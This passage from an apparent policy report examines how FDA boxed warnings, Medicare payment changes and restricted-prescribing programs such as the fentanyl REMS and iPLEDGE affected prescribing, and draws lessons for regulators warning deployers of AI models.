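A regulator could reach existing deployments sooner by copying the 2004 letter. It would name the use that should stop and tell deployers to find and review the products that already depend on that use. When the developer hosts the model, the warning should be easier to deliver than the letter was in Scotland, because the developer knows which companies hold accounts. Some deployers may switch to a similar model without the warning, as some Scottish doctors switched to haloperidol.

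A caveat that asks for continuing human review of a model's outputs is the least likely to work. Like the seven visits, it places a repeated burden on someone other than the regulator. The antidepressant case suggests that many deployers would skip the review and that some, if they feared lawsuits, would drop the feature, even for users it helped.

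## Anemia drugs: the same warning in dialysis and in cancer care

In March 2007 the FDA ordered a boxed warning for a group of anemia drugs that American dialysis centers and cancer clinics used heavily. By the end of 2008 use in cancer care had roughly halved, while the average dose in dialysis had barely changed. Medicare, the public insurer that covers most dialysis patients and many cancer patients, had meanwhile stopped paying for much of the cancer use but still paid dialysis centers for every dose. The episode therefore gives some idea of how payment affects the response to a caveat.

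The drugs, called erythropoiesis-stimulating agents (ESAs), act like a kidney hormone that stimulates the production of red blood cells. Failing kidneys make too little of this hormone, so nearly all dialysis patients are anemic. Chemotherapy can also cause anemia. ESAs let many patients avoid blood transfusions. Doctors judge the dose by hemoglobin, the protein in red cells that carries oxygen, or by hematocrit, the percentage of blood volume made up of red cells. The hematocrit figure is roughly three times the hemoglobin figure.

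Raising these levels to normal turned out to be dangerous. *Measuring Clinical Effectiveness in Practice* (Eliason, Heebsh and colleagues, 2023) describes a 1998 trial in dialysis patients with heart failure and a 2006 trial in kidney patients not yet on dialysis. In both, patients treated to a high target had more deaths and heart problems. *Trends in anemia management in US hemodialysis patients 2004–2010* reports that another trial published in 2006 found no benefit from a higher target. In cancer patients, there was also concern that the drugs made tumors grow faster and shortened survival.

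For kidney patients, the boxed warning told doctors to use the lowest dose that would avoid a transfusion. It said that deaths, heart attacks and strokes had increased when doctors kept hemoglobin above 12 grams per deciliter, a hematocrit of about 36%.

Dialysis centers had a financial reason to give more of the drugs. According to *End-Stage Renal Disease* (2006), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, Medicare paid centers a flat rate of about $128 per session and a separate amount for each dose of an ESA, set at 6% above the average sales price. That came to about $9.50 per 1,000 units. A center that bought at the average price kept about 54 cents of that, or about $10 a week on a typical patient. Large chains kept more because they also received rebates. According to Eliason's team, epoetin, the main ESA in dialysis, accounted for up to 25% of revenue and 40% of profits at DaVita,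 the largest chain.

The doctor who received the warning often didn't set the dose, either. American Medical News (2007) quotes Daniel Coyne, a kidney specialist, as saying that many doctors approved standing orders that in effect handed treatment to anemia managers employed by the for-profit chains.

### Dialysis doses before and after the warning

Thamer, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Influence of safety warnings on ESA prescribing among dialysis patients*, compared ESA prescribing in the 30 months before the warning with the 30 months from March 2007 on. They applied an interrupted time series analysis to Medicare claims for at least 215,000 hemodialysis patients a month to test for a change at the warning. ESAs then provided about 22% of the dialysis centers' income. The table gives average epoetin doses in units per week and the sudden change that the team reported at the warning.

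| Facilities | Before | After | Change | Reported step at the warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 19,486 | 18,191 | −7% | −882 (p = 0.26) |
| For-profit | 20,943 | 19,514 | −7% | Not significant (p = 0.44) |
| Nonprofit | 13,481 | 12,185 | −10% | −2,487 (p = 0.015) |
| For-profit chain 1 | 23,509 | 20,680 | −12% | −2,148 (p = 0.017) |
| For-profit chain 2 | 21,071 | 20,086 | −5% | −61 (p = 0.95) |
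| Hospital-based | 10,364 | 7,700 | −26% | Not reported |

Thamer and colleagues conclude that the warning did not change prescribing in dialysis overall. The 7% fall fits a slow decline that had begun earlier. They also conclude that nonprofit centers cut doses immediately but for-profit centers did not, which suggests that profit kept centers from responding to the warning.

The results for individual chains don't fit that explanation well. One of the two big for-profit chains cut its average dose by 12%, more than the nonprofits did as a group. At the largest nonprofit chain the dose rose (a reported step of +3,189 units, p = 0.016), though it started from the lowest level of any large or medium-sized chain. Thamer and colleagues point out that each chain's owner sets its own anemia protocol, so a single corporate decision could change dosing for a quarter of the country's patients.

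There is also a problem with the nonprofit result itself. Nonprofit doses were already falling by 90 units a month, or 2,700 over the 30 months before the warning. If they had then dropped by another 2,487 at once and gone on falling by the reported 30 a month, the average for the second period would have been about 4,260 units below the average for the first. The published averages differ by only 1,296. The figures fit much better if the 2,487 measures the gap between the start of the second period and the start of the whole study, in September 2004:

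2,487 + (30 × 15.5) − (90 × 15.5) = 1,557.

The 15.5 is the midpoint of months 1 to 30. On that reading, nonprofit doses had already fallen to about their post-warning level, so they did not drop at the warning. The same calculation shows no sudden drop in the overall dose either, so the main conclusion still holds.

It is also unclear whether most nonprofits reduced their doses. Hospital-based centers, which the study's tables class as nonprofit, treated a little over half of the nonprofit patients. Removing them from the averages leaves the other nonprofits at about 17,200 units a week both before and after the warning. The hospital-based centers also relied unusually heavily on darbepoetin, a longer-acting ESA that the study did not count, so part of their 26% fall could reflect a switch between two drugs that carried the same warning. Nonprofits gave lower doses than for-profits throughout,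 but the study is weak evidence that nonprofits responded to the warning and for-profits didn't.

The warning may still have had some effect. The share of monthly readings above a hematocrit of 36% fell from 51% to 41%, and the average dose at those levels fell by a fifth. However, the two 2006 trials had come out only months earlier, and doses for these patients were already declining. Medicare's spending on ESAs in dialysis also dipped in 2008, as Thamer and colleagues note, while its spending on injectable vitamin D rose 12% and on iron 4.8%. Perhaps the warning stopped doses from rising again, but 41% of readings were still above the level at which the FDA had warned of deaths.

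### What reduced use in cancer care

In cancer care, the fall in ESA use was large and quick. A study of 121,169 Medicare patients with one of five common cancers, reported by the American Society of Clinical Oncology (ASCO, 2014), found that the share with at least one ESA claim in a year rose from 12.4% in 2000 to 16.2% in 2006, then fell to 7.9% by 2008. ESA claims for chemotherapy patients in South Carolina's Medicaid program, which insures people on low incomes, fell from 2,243 in 2006 to 714 in 2008, according to *Erythropoiesis-Stimulating Agents in the Management of Anemia in Chronic Kidney Disease*, a historical review.

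Thamer and colleagues suggest one reason for the contrast with dialysis. They write that the March 2007 warning for cancer patients came with a requirement to discuss the risks with each patient and have the patient sign an acknowledgment form. But according to the FDA's *Information on Erythropoiesis-Stimulating Agents (ESA)*, the form was part of a REMS that the agency judged necessary in 2008, approved in February 2010 and had fully in place only in 2011. Use had halved before any patient had to sign, so the form can't explain the fall.

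Medicare's coverage decision is a much better candidate. On July 30, 2007, less than five months after the warning, Medicare limited payment for ESAs in cancer to patients whose hemoglobin was below 10, along with other conditions. The limit did not apply to kidney disease. A clinic that ignored it risked not being reimbursed for an expensive drug. In terms of the compliance rule set out earlier, the penalty was the price of the drug, and the chance of being caught was high because the insurer had to approve every claim. Dawn Hershman, who worked on the Medicare study, told ASCO that doctors take far more care to give a drug correctly when they won't be reimbursed otherwise.

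The annual figures can't separate the effect of a warning in March from that of a payment limit in July. ESA use among chemotherapy patients in Ontario began to fall only when the Canadian and American warnings came out in 2007, so the warnings may have mattered too. The best evidence on what doctors do without a profit at stake comes from the Veterans Administration (VA), the US health system for former soldiers, which pays its doctors a fixed salary.

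*End of an era of administering erythropoiesis stimulating agents* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2020) examined 91,233 courses of chemotherapy at the VA. In 2005 doctors gave epoetin in 22% of them and darbepoetin in 11%; by 2012 each figure was 1%. Use was already falling two years before the warning, after trials in 2003 had raised safety concerns. When the warning came, use dropped by a further 4.3 percentage points for epoetin and 3.1 for darbepoetin. Elsewhere use fell later and less far; among privately insured patients in 2012, the figures were 3.1% for epoetin and 2.6% for darbepoetin.

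So doctors who didn't profit from the drug seem to have acted on the evidence early and treated the warning as a further reason to cut back. Hoque's team add that salaried doctors may also have been less exposed to marketing, which was intense. Amgen, the maker of both drugs, paid $610 million to the federal government to settle allegations that it had over-promoted darbepoetin. But VA doctors had also used the drugs heavily at first, presumably because they believed the drugs helped, since they had no profit to gain. Blood clots and deaths did not measurably decline at the VA, perhaps because so few patients were taking the drugs by the end.

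### Why the FDA dropped the signed form

Under the REMS, doctors who gave ESAs to cancer patients and hospitals that dispensed the drugs had to become certified. Each patient also had to complete the form with the doctor before a new course of treatment. The program covered only cancer care, and there was never one for dialysis, where the first warning had the least effect.

In 2017 the FDA reviewed data from outpatient cancer practices for 2006 to 2014 on how many chemotherapy patients received an ESA, how many started it at a hemoglobin below 10, and how many started on the recommended dose. All three measures had improved alongside the Medicare limits and the agency's earlier actions. The REMS had "minimal impact" beyond that. Surveyed prescribers had acceptable knowledge of the risks, and the agency concluded that it could now communicate them through the label. It ended the REMS on April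 13, 2017.

The agency also wanted to reduce the burden on the health system, according to a letter to Amgen quoted in *Times Have Changed* (2017), an article in the trade publication Pink Sheet. The article comments that the FDA's reasons come close to admitting that the program was never necessary. That slightly overstates the evidence. The form arrived after most of the misuse had stopped, so it had little left to prevent, and the data can't show what it would have done in 2007. The REMS may even have had an effect at the VA, where the average hematocrit at which doctors started treatment dropped from 30% to 21% after the program began. But by then so few VA patients received an ESA that the average may reflect only a handful of very sick people.

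The record shows that the agency's strictest measure came last. It was fully implemented four years after the warning, and prescribers then had to complete its paperwork for six more years.

### Dialysis after the profit disappeared

In January 2011 Medicare stopped paying dialysis centers separately for injectable drugs and began paying a single "bundled" rate of about $230 per session, which covered the dialysis and the drugs. Centers had earned income from each extra dose, but now they had to pay for it out of the fixed rate. Dennis Cotter, one of Thamer's co-authors, had told American Medical News in 2007 that such a change might cut total doses at for-profit centers by as much as half.

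Eliason and colleagues report that the average dose of epoetin fell by 49.4% from its earlier peak. GAO's *End-Stage Renal Disease* (2012) found that 90% of dialysis patients were still receiving an ESA at the end of 2011, down from 95%, but they received about 30% less of it on average.

GAO's quarterly figures show when the fall happened. ESA use had been roughly level from 2007 to the middle of 2009. In the third quarter of 2010, when Medicare published the final payment rule, it was 4.6% below its 2007 average. It was 13% below in the next quarter and 22.1% below by the second quarter of 2011. Then, on June 24, 2011, the FDA changed the label again, dropped its target range for hemoglobin and told doctors to use only enough to reduce the need for transfusions. By the end of the year use was 36.8% below the 2007 average. So a little over half of the fall after the final rule came before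 the new label:

(22.1 − 4.6) / (36.8 − 4.6) = 0.54.

The cause of the rest is harder to settle. Eliason's team argue that the second warning contributed little. The decline had begun eight months earlier, use of other injectable drugs without a warning also fell when the payment changed, and the sharp drop in mid-2011 occurred at one large chain that had just renegotiated its contract with Amgen. But kidney specialists told GAO that the loss of the minimum target might have reduced use, and *Erythropoiesis-stimulating agent dosing, haemoglobin and ferritin levels in UK haemodialysis patients 2005–13* cites American survey data in which doses fell fastest between June and August 2011. The second label may have worked better than the first because following it now saved the centers money.

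Nonprofit centers responded to the new payment about as strongly as for-profit ones. Between January 2010 and December 2011, the average dose fell by 42% at nonprofits and 38% at for-profits, according to *Major declines in epoetin dosing after prospective payment system*. It fell by 47% at DaVita, 29% at its main rival Fresenius, and 52% at DCI, a nonprofit chain. Eliason and colleagues report that for-profits cut more, but they compare the cuts in units rather than percentages, and for-profits started from higher doses. Nonprofits also have to cover their costs, and before 2011 they too were paid for every dose.

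Lower doses probably saved lives, though the estimate is imprecise. Patients living at high altitude need less epoetin, so the payment change reduced doses less at centers there. Comparing centers at different altitudes, Eliason's team estimated that a 1% higher dose raises the monthly death rate by 0.4%, with a 95% confidence interval from just above zero to about 0.8%. But lower doses also led to more transfusions, which rose by 21.5% after the reform. Medicare paid for transfusions separately, so a center that gave too little epoetin did not bear the expense.

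### How much of this was money?

The contrast between dialysis and cancer in 2007 is weaker evidence about payment than it first appears. A dialysis patient's anemia is usually permanent, and repeated transfusions can spoil the chance of a kidney transplant. Anemia from chemotherapy often passes, so a cancer doctor can more easily wait or give a single transfusion. The risk in cancer care was faster tumor growth, which defeats the purpose of treatment, while the heart risks in dialysis depended on how far the doctor raised the blood count. A doctor could therefore obey the dialysis warning fully without taking any patient off the drug. The studies of cancer care mostly measured the share of patients on the drug, while those of dialysis mostly measured the size of the dose.

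Kidney disease alone doesn't explain the weak response. Among kidney patients not on dialysis, ESA use fell markedly between 2006 and 2015, according to *Trends in anemia care in non-dialysis-dependent chronic kidney disease (CKD) patients*. But that period included both warnings and several trials.

The comparison within dialysis is much cleaner, because the drug, the disease and most of the companies stayed the same. In 2007 the information changed but the payment did not, and doses hardly moved. Doses began to fall steeply after Medicare published the final rule for the 2011 payment change, months before the FDA revised its warning. *Payment systems for dialysis and their effects* reports that use also fell far more in the US than in the other countries that a long-running dialysis survey followed from 2010 to 2013. New research is therefore an unlikely cause, since doctors everywhere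 could read it. However, centers may have cut doses so readily in 2011 partly because they had already learned from the first warning and the trials that it was safe to do so. In that case the information mattered, but it had no effect until acting on it stopped costing them money.

### When a deployer earns money from the risky use

Some deployers of AI models are in the same position as the dialysis centers before 2011. A hypothetical company, for example, sells 50,000 automated house valuations a year and earns $3 on each. A regulator warns that the underlying model is unreliable for unusual houses, which make up 10,000 of those valuations. If the company stops valuing unusual houses, it loses $30,000 a year in profit, before any spending on safeguards. If it expects stopping to prevent only $20,000 in claims, it will continue, even if it believes the warning.

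Suppose its main customer, a bank, switches to a flat annual fee for valuing all its houses and agrees to pay a human surveyor to handle the unusual ones. The company then loses nothing by leaving those houses out, and it saves the cost of running the model, so the same warning would probably work. But the company has a reason to skimp on checking the remaining houses, and to send the surveyor difficult ones that the model could have handled, much as dialysis centers gained when a hospital gave the transfusion. A flat fee would need some measure of quality alongside it.

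Few AI regulators could copy what Medicare did, because Medicare was also the main customer. Insurers, governments that buy AI services and other large customers have some of the same power and could refuse to pay for uses that a caveat warns against. Before relying on a warning, a regulator without such an ally could at least check whether deployers are paid more when they ignore it.

The standing orders suggest that a caveat meant to reduce use or automation has to reach the person who sets the defaults. In a large company, the employee who sees a warning on screen may be working with settings that head office chose.

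## Fentanyl and isotretinoin: restricted prescribing programs

Dialysis centers could disregard the 2007 warning because nothing stopped them from buying the drug. For a few dangerous drugs, the FDA goes further and requires a check before the pharmacy can dispense them. Fast-acting fentanyl, the acne drug isotretinoin, the lung-artery drug bosentan and the antipsychotic clozapine have all had this requirement, though what was checked ranged from a signature to a blood count.

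### The steps of the fentanyl program

Fentanyl is an opioid 50 to 100 times as strong as morphine. Its fast-acting versions are lozenges, tablets and sprays that deliver the drug through the lining of the mouth or nose. They treat breakthrough cancer pain, which flares up suddenly despite a patient's regular painkillers. The FDA approved them only for cancer patients who already take opioids around the clock and have become tolerant to them. Patients who aren't tolerant can stop breathing after taking the drug. Under the label, patients count as tolerant if they have taken at least 60 mg of oral morphine a day, or the equivalent, for at least a week.

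Earlier safety programs for individual brands relied mainly on education, and they failed to keep the drug from such patients. Some people died after taking it for migraine or back pain. The FDA therefore required a REMS for the whole class, which started in March 2012. A briefing that the FDA (2018) wrote for its advisers describes the main steps:

1. The prescriber took a training course, passed a knowledge test and enrolled.
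2. The prescriber and the patient signed an agreement about the risks. The prescriber had ten working days from the first prescription to send it in, and the patient could receive up to three prescriptions in the meantime.
3. The pharmacy also trained and enrolled. It sent each prescription through the software it already used for insurance claims, and the program's database confirmed the enrolments and the agreement before the pharmacist dispensed the drug.
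4. Wholesalers supplied only enrolled pharmacies.
5. The makers, acting as a group, ran the databases, surveyed the participants and reported to the FDA every year. They could also warn, suspend or remove anyone who broke the rules.

None of these steps required proof that the patient was tolerant. The closest was a line in the agreement where the prescriber declared, "My patient is opioid tolerant." Makers and some doctors complained that this line restricted doctors' judgment. In November 2013 the FDA replaced it with one that began "I understand that patients considered opioid tolerant are" and then listed the doses. After this change, a doctor could honestly sign the agreement for a patient who was not tolerant. The FDA later told its advisers that the change had not altered anyone's responsibilities, but that its effect on prescribing was unclear.

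### Doctors knew the rule and often broke it

Rollman, Heyward and colleagues (2019) used a freedom of information request to obtain 4,877 pages of the fentanyl program's records for *Assessment of the FDA Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy*. A year after the program began, 87.4% of surveyed prescribers knew that patients without opioid tolerance must not receive the drug, and after five years 91.8% did. The FDA and the drug's makers had agreed to count 65% as adequate, so the training succeeded by that measure.

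The makers' analyses of prescription records, however, showed that after five years, between 34.6% and 55.4% of patients on each product had not been opioid-tolerant when they received it.

Ignorance of the limit is unlikely to explain a gap this large. In the fourth year, 34.2% of surveyed prescribers said they gave the drug to tolerant patients with chronic pain not caused by cancer. Their stated reasons were that it worked well, that it worked fast, or that other drugs had failed. A year later, only 18.4% of surveyed prescribers believed the FDA had approved that use. The two surveys asked different people different questions, but together they suggest that many doctors knew about the limit and disagreed with it. The surveys probably overstate what prescribers knew, because only about 6% of those contacted answered before each survey closed at roughly 300 responses, and respondents were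 paid $125.

The FDA said in 2018 that the program was not necessarily meant to prevent prescribing outside the approved use. The label, however, ruled out giving the drug to patients who were not opioid-tolerant, because it could kill them. Scott Gottlieb, then head of the FDA, said in 2019 that there might be "a disconnect between prescriber knowledge and prescriber behavior."

The makers could have removed prescribers who broke their rules, which listed prescribing to a non-tolerant patient as a violation. But Rollman and colleagues found that the makers had reported no such violations and no removals for inappropriate prescribing. The makers looked for violations in call-center records, voluntary reports and the enrolment database, none of which would normally show what other opioids a patient was taking. They could easily count missing forms, and in the year to October 2017 they identified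 28 prescribers who each had at least five patients without a signed agreement.

A small audit would have found the problem. If 42% of patients were not tolerant, the lowest overall estimate for the program's early years, the chance that ten randomly chosen patients would all be tolerant is

0.58¹⁰ ≈ 0.004, or less than half a percent.

The makers also had little reason to look, since removing a prescriber meant losing a customer.

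### How the definition of tolerance affects the estimates

The range of 34.6% to 55.4% reflects differences between products, since each maker analysed its own. Definitions matter more when we compare these figures with other research. *Association of a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy Program* (Fleischman, Auth and colleagues, 2019) uses data from Medicare patients. *Assessment of Potentially Inappropriate Prescribing of Opioid Analgesics Requiring Prior Opioid Tolerance* (Jeffery, Chaisson and colleagues, 2020) uses claims from a large private insurer, including some of its Medicare plans.

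| Analysis | Who counted as tolerant | Share not tolerant |
|---|---|---|
| Makers' fourth-year report | Patients with a sufficient daily dose for 7 continuous days just before the fentanyl | 51%, or as many as 42%, depending on the account |
| Fleischman and colleagues, 2010–2014 | Patients whose average daily dose was high enough over any one of five periods, from the past 7 days to the past 90 | 30% before the program |
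| Jeffery and colleagues, 2007–2016 | Patients with a sufficient dose on each of the past 7 days | 36% |

Suppose a patient took 90 mg of morphine a day for 62 days and then stopped for four weeks. The average over the past 90 days is

(90 × 62) / 90 = 62 mg a day,

which is just above the 60 mg threshold. Fleischman's team would count this patient as tolerant, although much of the tolerance has probably worn off. Jeffery's team would not. A strict rule can also err the other way, by excluding a patient who refilled a regular prescription two days late. And insurance records miss opioids that a patient bought with cash or through another insurer, so some patients who look non-tolerant were not.

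Rollman and colleagues give 51% for the makers' fourth-year report, and the FDA gives 42%. The FDA's figure seems to cover only patients starting the drug, which may explain the difference. Neither source gives a figure for the years before the program, so we can't tell from these figures whether the program made things better or worse.

### What changed when the program began

Fleischman's team could measure the change, because they applied one definition throughout. They ran an interrupted time series on Medicare prescriptions from 2010 to 2014. When the program started, the share of first prescriptions that went to non-tolerant patients dropped by 22.5%, from a base of about 30%. It then declined by about 2% a month. If that rate held until the end of 2014, the share would have reached

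30% × 0.775 × 0.98³³ ≈ 12%.

The 12% is far below the makers' figures, which cover different patients and use a stricter definition, so it is best read as evidence of a fall, not as a reliable level. Jeffery and colleagues found a change in the same direction, with the tolerant share of new patients 18.4 percentage points higher in 2016 than in 2007 (uncertainty range about 8 to 29 points), but their study was not designed to isolate the program's effect.

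Medicare prescriptions for fast-acting fentanyl fell by 26.7% at the start of the program, while prescriptions for opioids as a whole did not change. About a year later, fentanyl prescriptions began to rise, and they returned to nearly their old level. The number of prescribers stayed lower, so each wrote more prescriptions on average. The rise coincided with the success of Subsys, a fentanyl spray that its maker promoted aggressively and possibly illegally, according to reports that Fleischman and colleagues cite. The company had also helped prescribers and patients meet the program's requirements, which it had good reason to do because it profited from each sale.

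The initial drop was also about the same, 27%, for patients with and without cancer. If the program had mainly discouraged unapproved uses, the drop would have been larger among those without cancer. The paperwork probably put off doctors who prescribed the drug only occasionally, whatever they prescribed it for. This may also explain some of the fall in the share of non-tolerant patients. If occasional prescribers chose patients less carefully, their departure would lower that share even if the remaining doctors prescribed as before.

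Medicare patients were also atypical in one respect, since the FDA found that prescriptions across all American retail pharmacies fell every year, from about 167,000 in 2010 to 40,000 in 2017. The agency couldn't tell how much of the decline was due to the program, insurers, or growing concern about opioids. Abuse per prescription appeared to rise, though the number of cases was small.

### A stricter gate, nine years later

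The FDA was slow to respond. It asked the makers for an analysis of tolerance in August 2015, more than three years after the program began. In December 2017 it concluded that the program was "not meeting its overall goal or most of the objectives." According to *FDA's Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies* (2020), a report by the US health department's Office of Inspector General, the agency reacted to poor data mainly by asking for better data, and had limited power to force the makers to comply. The makers, who sold the drug, also ran the program and collected most of the evidence about it.

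The FDA announced new rules in March 2019 and approved them in December 2020. Its *Questions and Answers* (2024) explains that the prescriber now had to document the patient's tolerance with every outpatient prescription. The pharmacist had to verify it before dispensing the drug, for example by checking the state's database of opioid prescriptions. Prescribers also had to retrain, pass a new knowledge test and enter each patient in a registry. The FDA told the makers in a letter that the data it had were insufficient for monitoring harm to patients.

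These rules took full effect on March 29, 2021, and FDA's *Changes to the TIRF REMS Implemented on March 29, 2021* acknowledged complaints about the rollout. The rules required pharmacists, for the first time, to check whether the drug was safe for each patient. But the drug was not on the market long enough to test this requirement well. The makers stopped production on September 30, 2024, when fewer than 150 patients were still taking it, down from about 5,000 in 2017. The FDA says it did not request this. The stricter rules may have hastened the decline, but use had already been falling for a decade. With so few patients, even a large drop in the share who were non-tolerant would be hard to distinguish from chance.

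### Isotretinoin: a gate that checks a test result

Isotretinoin clears severe acne but can cause serious birth defects if a patient takes it while pregnant. Starting in 2002, a program called SMART asked doctors to put a yellow sticker on each prescription to certify that the patient had tested negative for pregnancy. Pharmacists checked for the sticker but had no way to confirm the test.

In March 2006 the FDA replaced the stickers with iPLEDGE, a central database. A patient who could become pregnant needed two negative pregnancy tests before starting and another before each monthly supply. Each month the doctor entered the result and the patient's two methods of contraception, and the patient answered questions about the risks. Patients who committed to abstinence did not have to name contraceptives. The pharmacist could dispense the drug only after the database authorised it, and the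 patient had only days to collect it.

iPLEDGE restricted prescribing much more tightly than the first fentanyl program, but its measured effect was small. Shin, Cheetham and colleagues (2011), in *The Impact of the iPLEDGE Program on Isotretinoin Fetal Exposure in an Integrated Health Care System*, compared it with the earlier sticker program among California patients of Kaiser Permanente, a large health system. There were 3.11 pregnancies during treatment per 1,000 courses under the sticker program and 2.67 under iPLEDGE, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.69).

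There were only 29 pregnancies in 9,912 courses, so the study could have missed a worthwhile effect. The rates imply 18 pregnancies before the change and 11 after. The ratio of the rates is 0.86, and the standard error of its logarithm is about

√(1/18 + 1/11) ≈ 0.38.

The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from a 60% fall to an 80% rise. The study can't rule out that iPLEDGE halved the rate, but provides no good evidence that it did.

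National reports are more numerous but harder to interpret. *US Food and Drug Administration Reports of Pregnancy and Pregnancy-Related Adverse Events Associated With Isotretinoin* (Tkachenko, Singer and colleagues, 2019) counts 6,740 pregnancies reported to the FDA from 1997 to 2017. Reports peaked at 768 in 2006 and were between 218 and 310 a year from 2011. iPLEDGE itself required people to report pregnancies, which probably inflated the 2006 figure and exaggerated the later decline. The counts also don't account for changes in how many patients took the drug.

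The result may be weak partly because a pregnancy test can only keep the drug from patients who are already pregnant. A patient could still conceive during the next month, and the database relied on what patients said about contraception to prevent that. Doctors under the sticker program were also supposed to test, and many presumably did. The comparison is therefore between two ways of enforcing a test, and it provides little evidence of how many more pregnancies there would have been with no test at all.

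### Bosentan: a monthly test that often left no record

Bosentan treats high blood pressure in the arteries of the lungs. It can damage the liver, so patients need monthly blood tests. The drug was available only through a restricted program in which the prescriber declared that testing had been ordered and done, and the patient confirmed the tests.

In *Adherence to risk evaluation and mitigation strategies (REMS) requirements* (2015), Blanchette, Nunes and colleagues looked for those tests in the insurance claims of 742 patients who started the drug between 2001 and 2013. Only 70.5% had a recorded test in the 90 days before their first supply. Among patients who received at least 12 supplies, between 53% and 64% had a recent test on record at any given refill. A 2006 letter reminding doctors about the tests made no visible difference.

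Claims data miss some tests, such as those at free clinics or through programs the maker paid for. The study also counted any hospital stay of two days or more as including a test, which could overstate testing. In a second insurance database, 50% of patients had a test within 35 days before a supply, or 62% if hospital stays were counted. Missing records could explain part of the gap, but its size in both databases suggests that patients often received the drug without the test. The FDA tightened the requirements in October 2012, too late for the study to measure the effect.

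Like the first fentanyl program, the bosentan program relied on people's statements that they had met the condition. A pharmacist who needs only a statement can dispense the drug even if the test never happened, which requiring the test result would prevent.

### What gates cost doctors and patients

By the program's sixth year, fentanyl prescriptions that the database initially rejected took nearly seven days on average to process, up from about two days in the second year. Half still went through within about two days, so a minority waited much longer. Some of those patients presumably had cancer and were in severe pain. The FDA told its advisers that its plan for assessing the program had not included patients' access to the drug or the burden on doctors.

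For *Physician experiences with and perceptions of risk evaluation and mitigation strategy programs*, Sarpatwari, Brown and colleagues (2023) interviewed 31 doctors who prescribed one of four other restricted drugs, for conditions including multiple sclerosis and epilepsy. Most said the programs had little effect on their practice because they would have done the tests anyway. One said the forms took about a minute, while another said they doubled the work. A doctor who prescribed riociguat, a lung drug that requires monthly pregnancy tests, said that without the program "we probably would be a little slacker." Nearly all the doctors worked at academic hospitals, and several thought the programs were more useful for doctors who rarely saw the disease.

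Some doctors also said the extra oversight made them more comfortable prescribing the drug. That may be a benefit when the oversight is effective, since more patients safely get a useful treatment, but the same comfort could increase the harm when the oversight is as weak as fentanyl's.

Patients faced burdens that doctors did not always see. In *Patient and Caregiver Experiences With and Perceptions of Risk Evaluation and Mitigation*, Sarpatwari, Brown and colleagues (2022) interviewed 63 patients and caregivers about the same four drugs, and 54% described difficulties getting the drug that were unrelated to insurance. One patient on riociguat waited almost a month for the forms and a certified pharmacy. Others had to visit a doctor's office every month for a pregnancy test they felt they could have taken at home.

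About a third of those interviewed thought the program existed for the benefit of the drug maker or the doctor. One patient saw it as a way for the company to protect itself if many people were later harmed. Most participants said the program either had no effect on their decision to take the drug or made them feel better about it. One remembered signing the form almost without reading it because they were desperate for a treatment. Such a signature doesn't show that the patient has weighed the risk, though it may help a company in court.

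### Why the FDA ended the clozapine program

Clozapine treats schizophrenia that has not responded to other drugs and reduces suicidal behavior. In rare cases it causes a severe loss of neutrophils, the white blood cells that fight infection. Patients have blood tests every week for six months, every two weeks for the next six, and monthly after that. Under the REMS, doctors reported the counts to a central registry, and pharmacists needed its authorisation before dispensing the drug.

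The authorisation requirement could therefore interrupt treatment for people at high risk of relapse. A new version of the registry caused so many problems in November 2021 that the FDA told pharmacists it would not act against them for dispensing without authorisation. In November 2024, the FDA's advisers voted 14 to 1 that the program was no longer needed for safe use. The FDA stopped expecting doctors, pharmacists and patients to take part in February 2025 and formally ended the program that June.

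The agency said that the risk of severe neutropenia (the loss of these cells) remained, but that the program was no longer necessary for the drug's benefits to outweigh its risks. Ending the program would reduce the burden on the health system and make the drug easier to get. The boxed warning and the recommended schedule of blood tests stayed on the label.

That reasoning is plausible for clozapine, because psychiatrists had tested patients' blood for decades and the habit was strong. The FDA gave similar reasons for ending the signed form for anemia drugs in 2017. But doctors who keep testing after a restriction is lifted may do so partly because the restriction made testing a habit. Doctors have no such habit with a new product, so the clozapine decision is a poor argument against starting with a restriction.

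### Which steps changed conduct

Training alone seems to have done little. Most fentanyl prescribers knew the rule about tolerance, but violations were still widespread. Paperwork had a stronger effect but was poorly targeted, because it reduced prescribing equally for patients with and without cancer.

How pharmacies performed the check also mattered. At ordinary pharmacies, claims software did it automatically, and the makers learned of only nine cases in the program's sixth year in which a pharmacy skipped the check or ignored a rejection. Pharmacies reported these cases themselves, so the true number was probably higher. The health systems for veterans and the military did not use that software and had to phone or fax the program. They dispensed 54% and 63% of prescriptions, respectively, without authorisation. Neither system obviously profits from selling fentanyl, so the inconvenience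 of the check is a more likely explanation than money.

Even a reliable automatic check enforces only the conditions it tests. The original fentanyl software checked fairly reliably for enrolments and a signed form, yet a large share of patients were not opioid-tolerant. The makers' annual reports made this easy to overlook. *Pragmatic applications of implementation science frameworks to regulatory science* (Huynh, Toyserkani and Morrato, 2021) examined 674 measures that the FDA had set for assessing 23 restricted programs. The measures focused more on how each program operated than on patients' health, and none tested the assumptions behind the program's design.

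The fentanyl case can't show whether the threat of removal works, because the makers never seem to have removed anyone for inappropriate prescribing. A regulator could have cheaply raised the chance of detection by having someone who did not sell the drug conduct random audits.

An AI developer that hosts its own model can run an automatic check much as the pharmacies did, and some already vet customers before giving them access. Suppose a regulator allows a model to screen loan applications only if a person reviews every rejection. A customer who ticks "I understand that rejections require human review" is in the position of the fentanyl prescriber after 2013. A stricter check would hold back each rejection until a named reviewer approved it. This would show that someone approved the rejection, but not that they read the application, so the regulator would still need to audit a sample.

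## Makena and Aduhelm: approval on condition of a later trial

The fentanyl and isotretinoin programs required doctors, pharmacists or patients to take certain steps before the drug was dispensed, but accelerated approval places no such requirements on them. The FDA uses this route for drugs that treat a serious condition with no good alternative. The maker can sell the drug based on an indirect measure of benefit, but must then run a confirmatory trial. If the trial fails, the FDA can withdraw the approval, but the drug stays on sale until the agency acts or the maker withdraws it.

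The FDA approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, and Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug, on condition that later trials confirm their benefit. Makena became standard care and stayed on the market for three and a half years after its confirmatory trial failed. Hardly anyone used Aduhelm, although its trial had not failed.

### Makena's two trials

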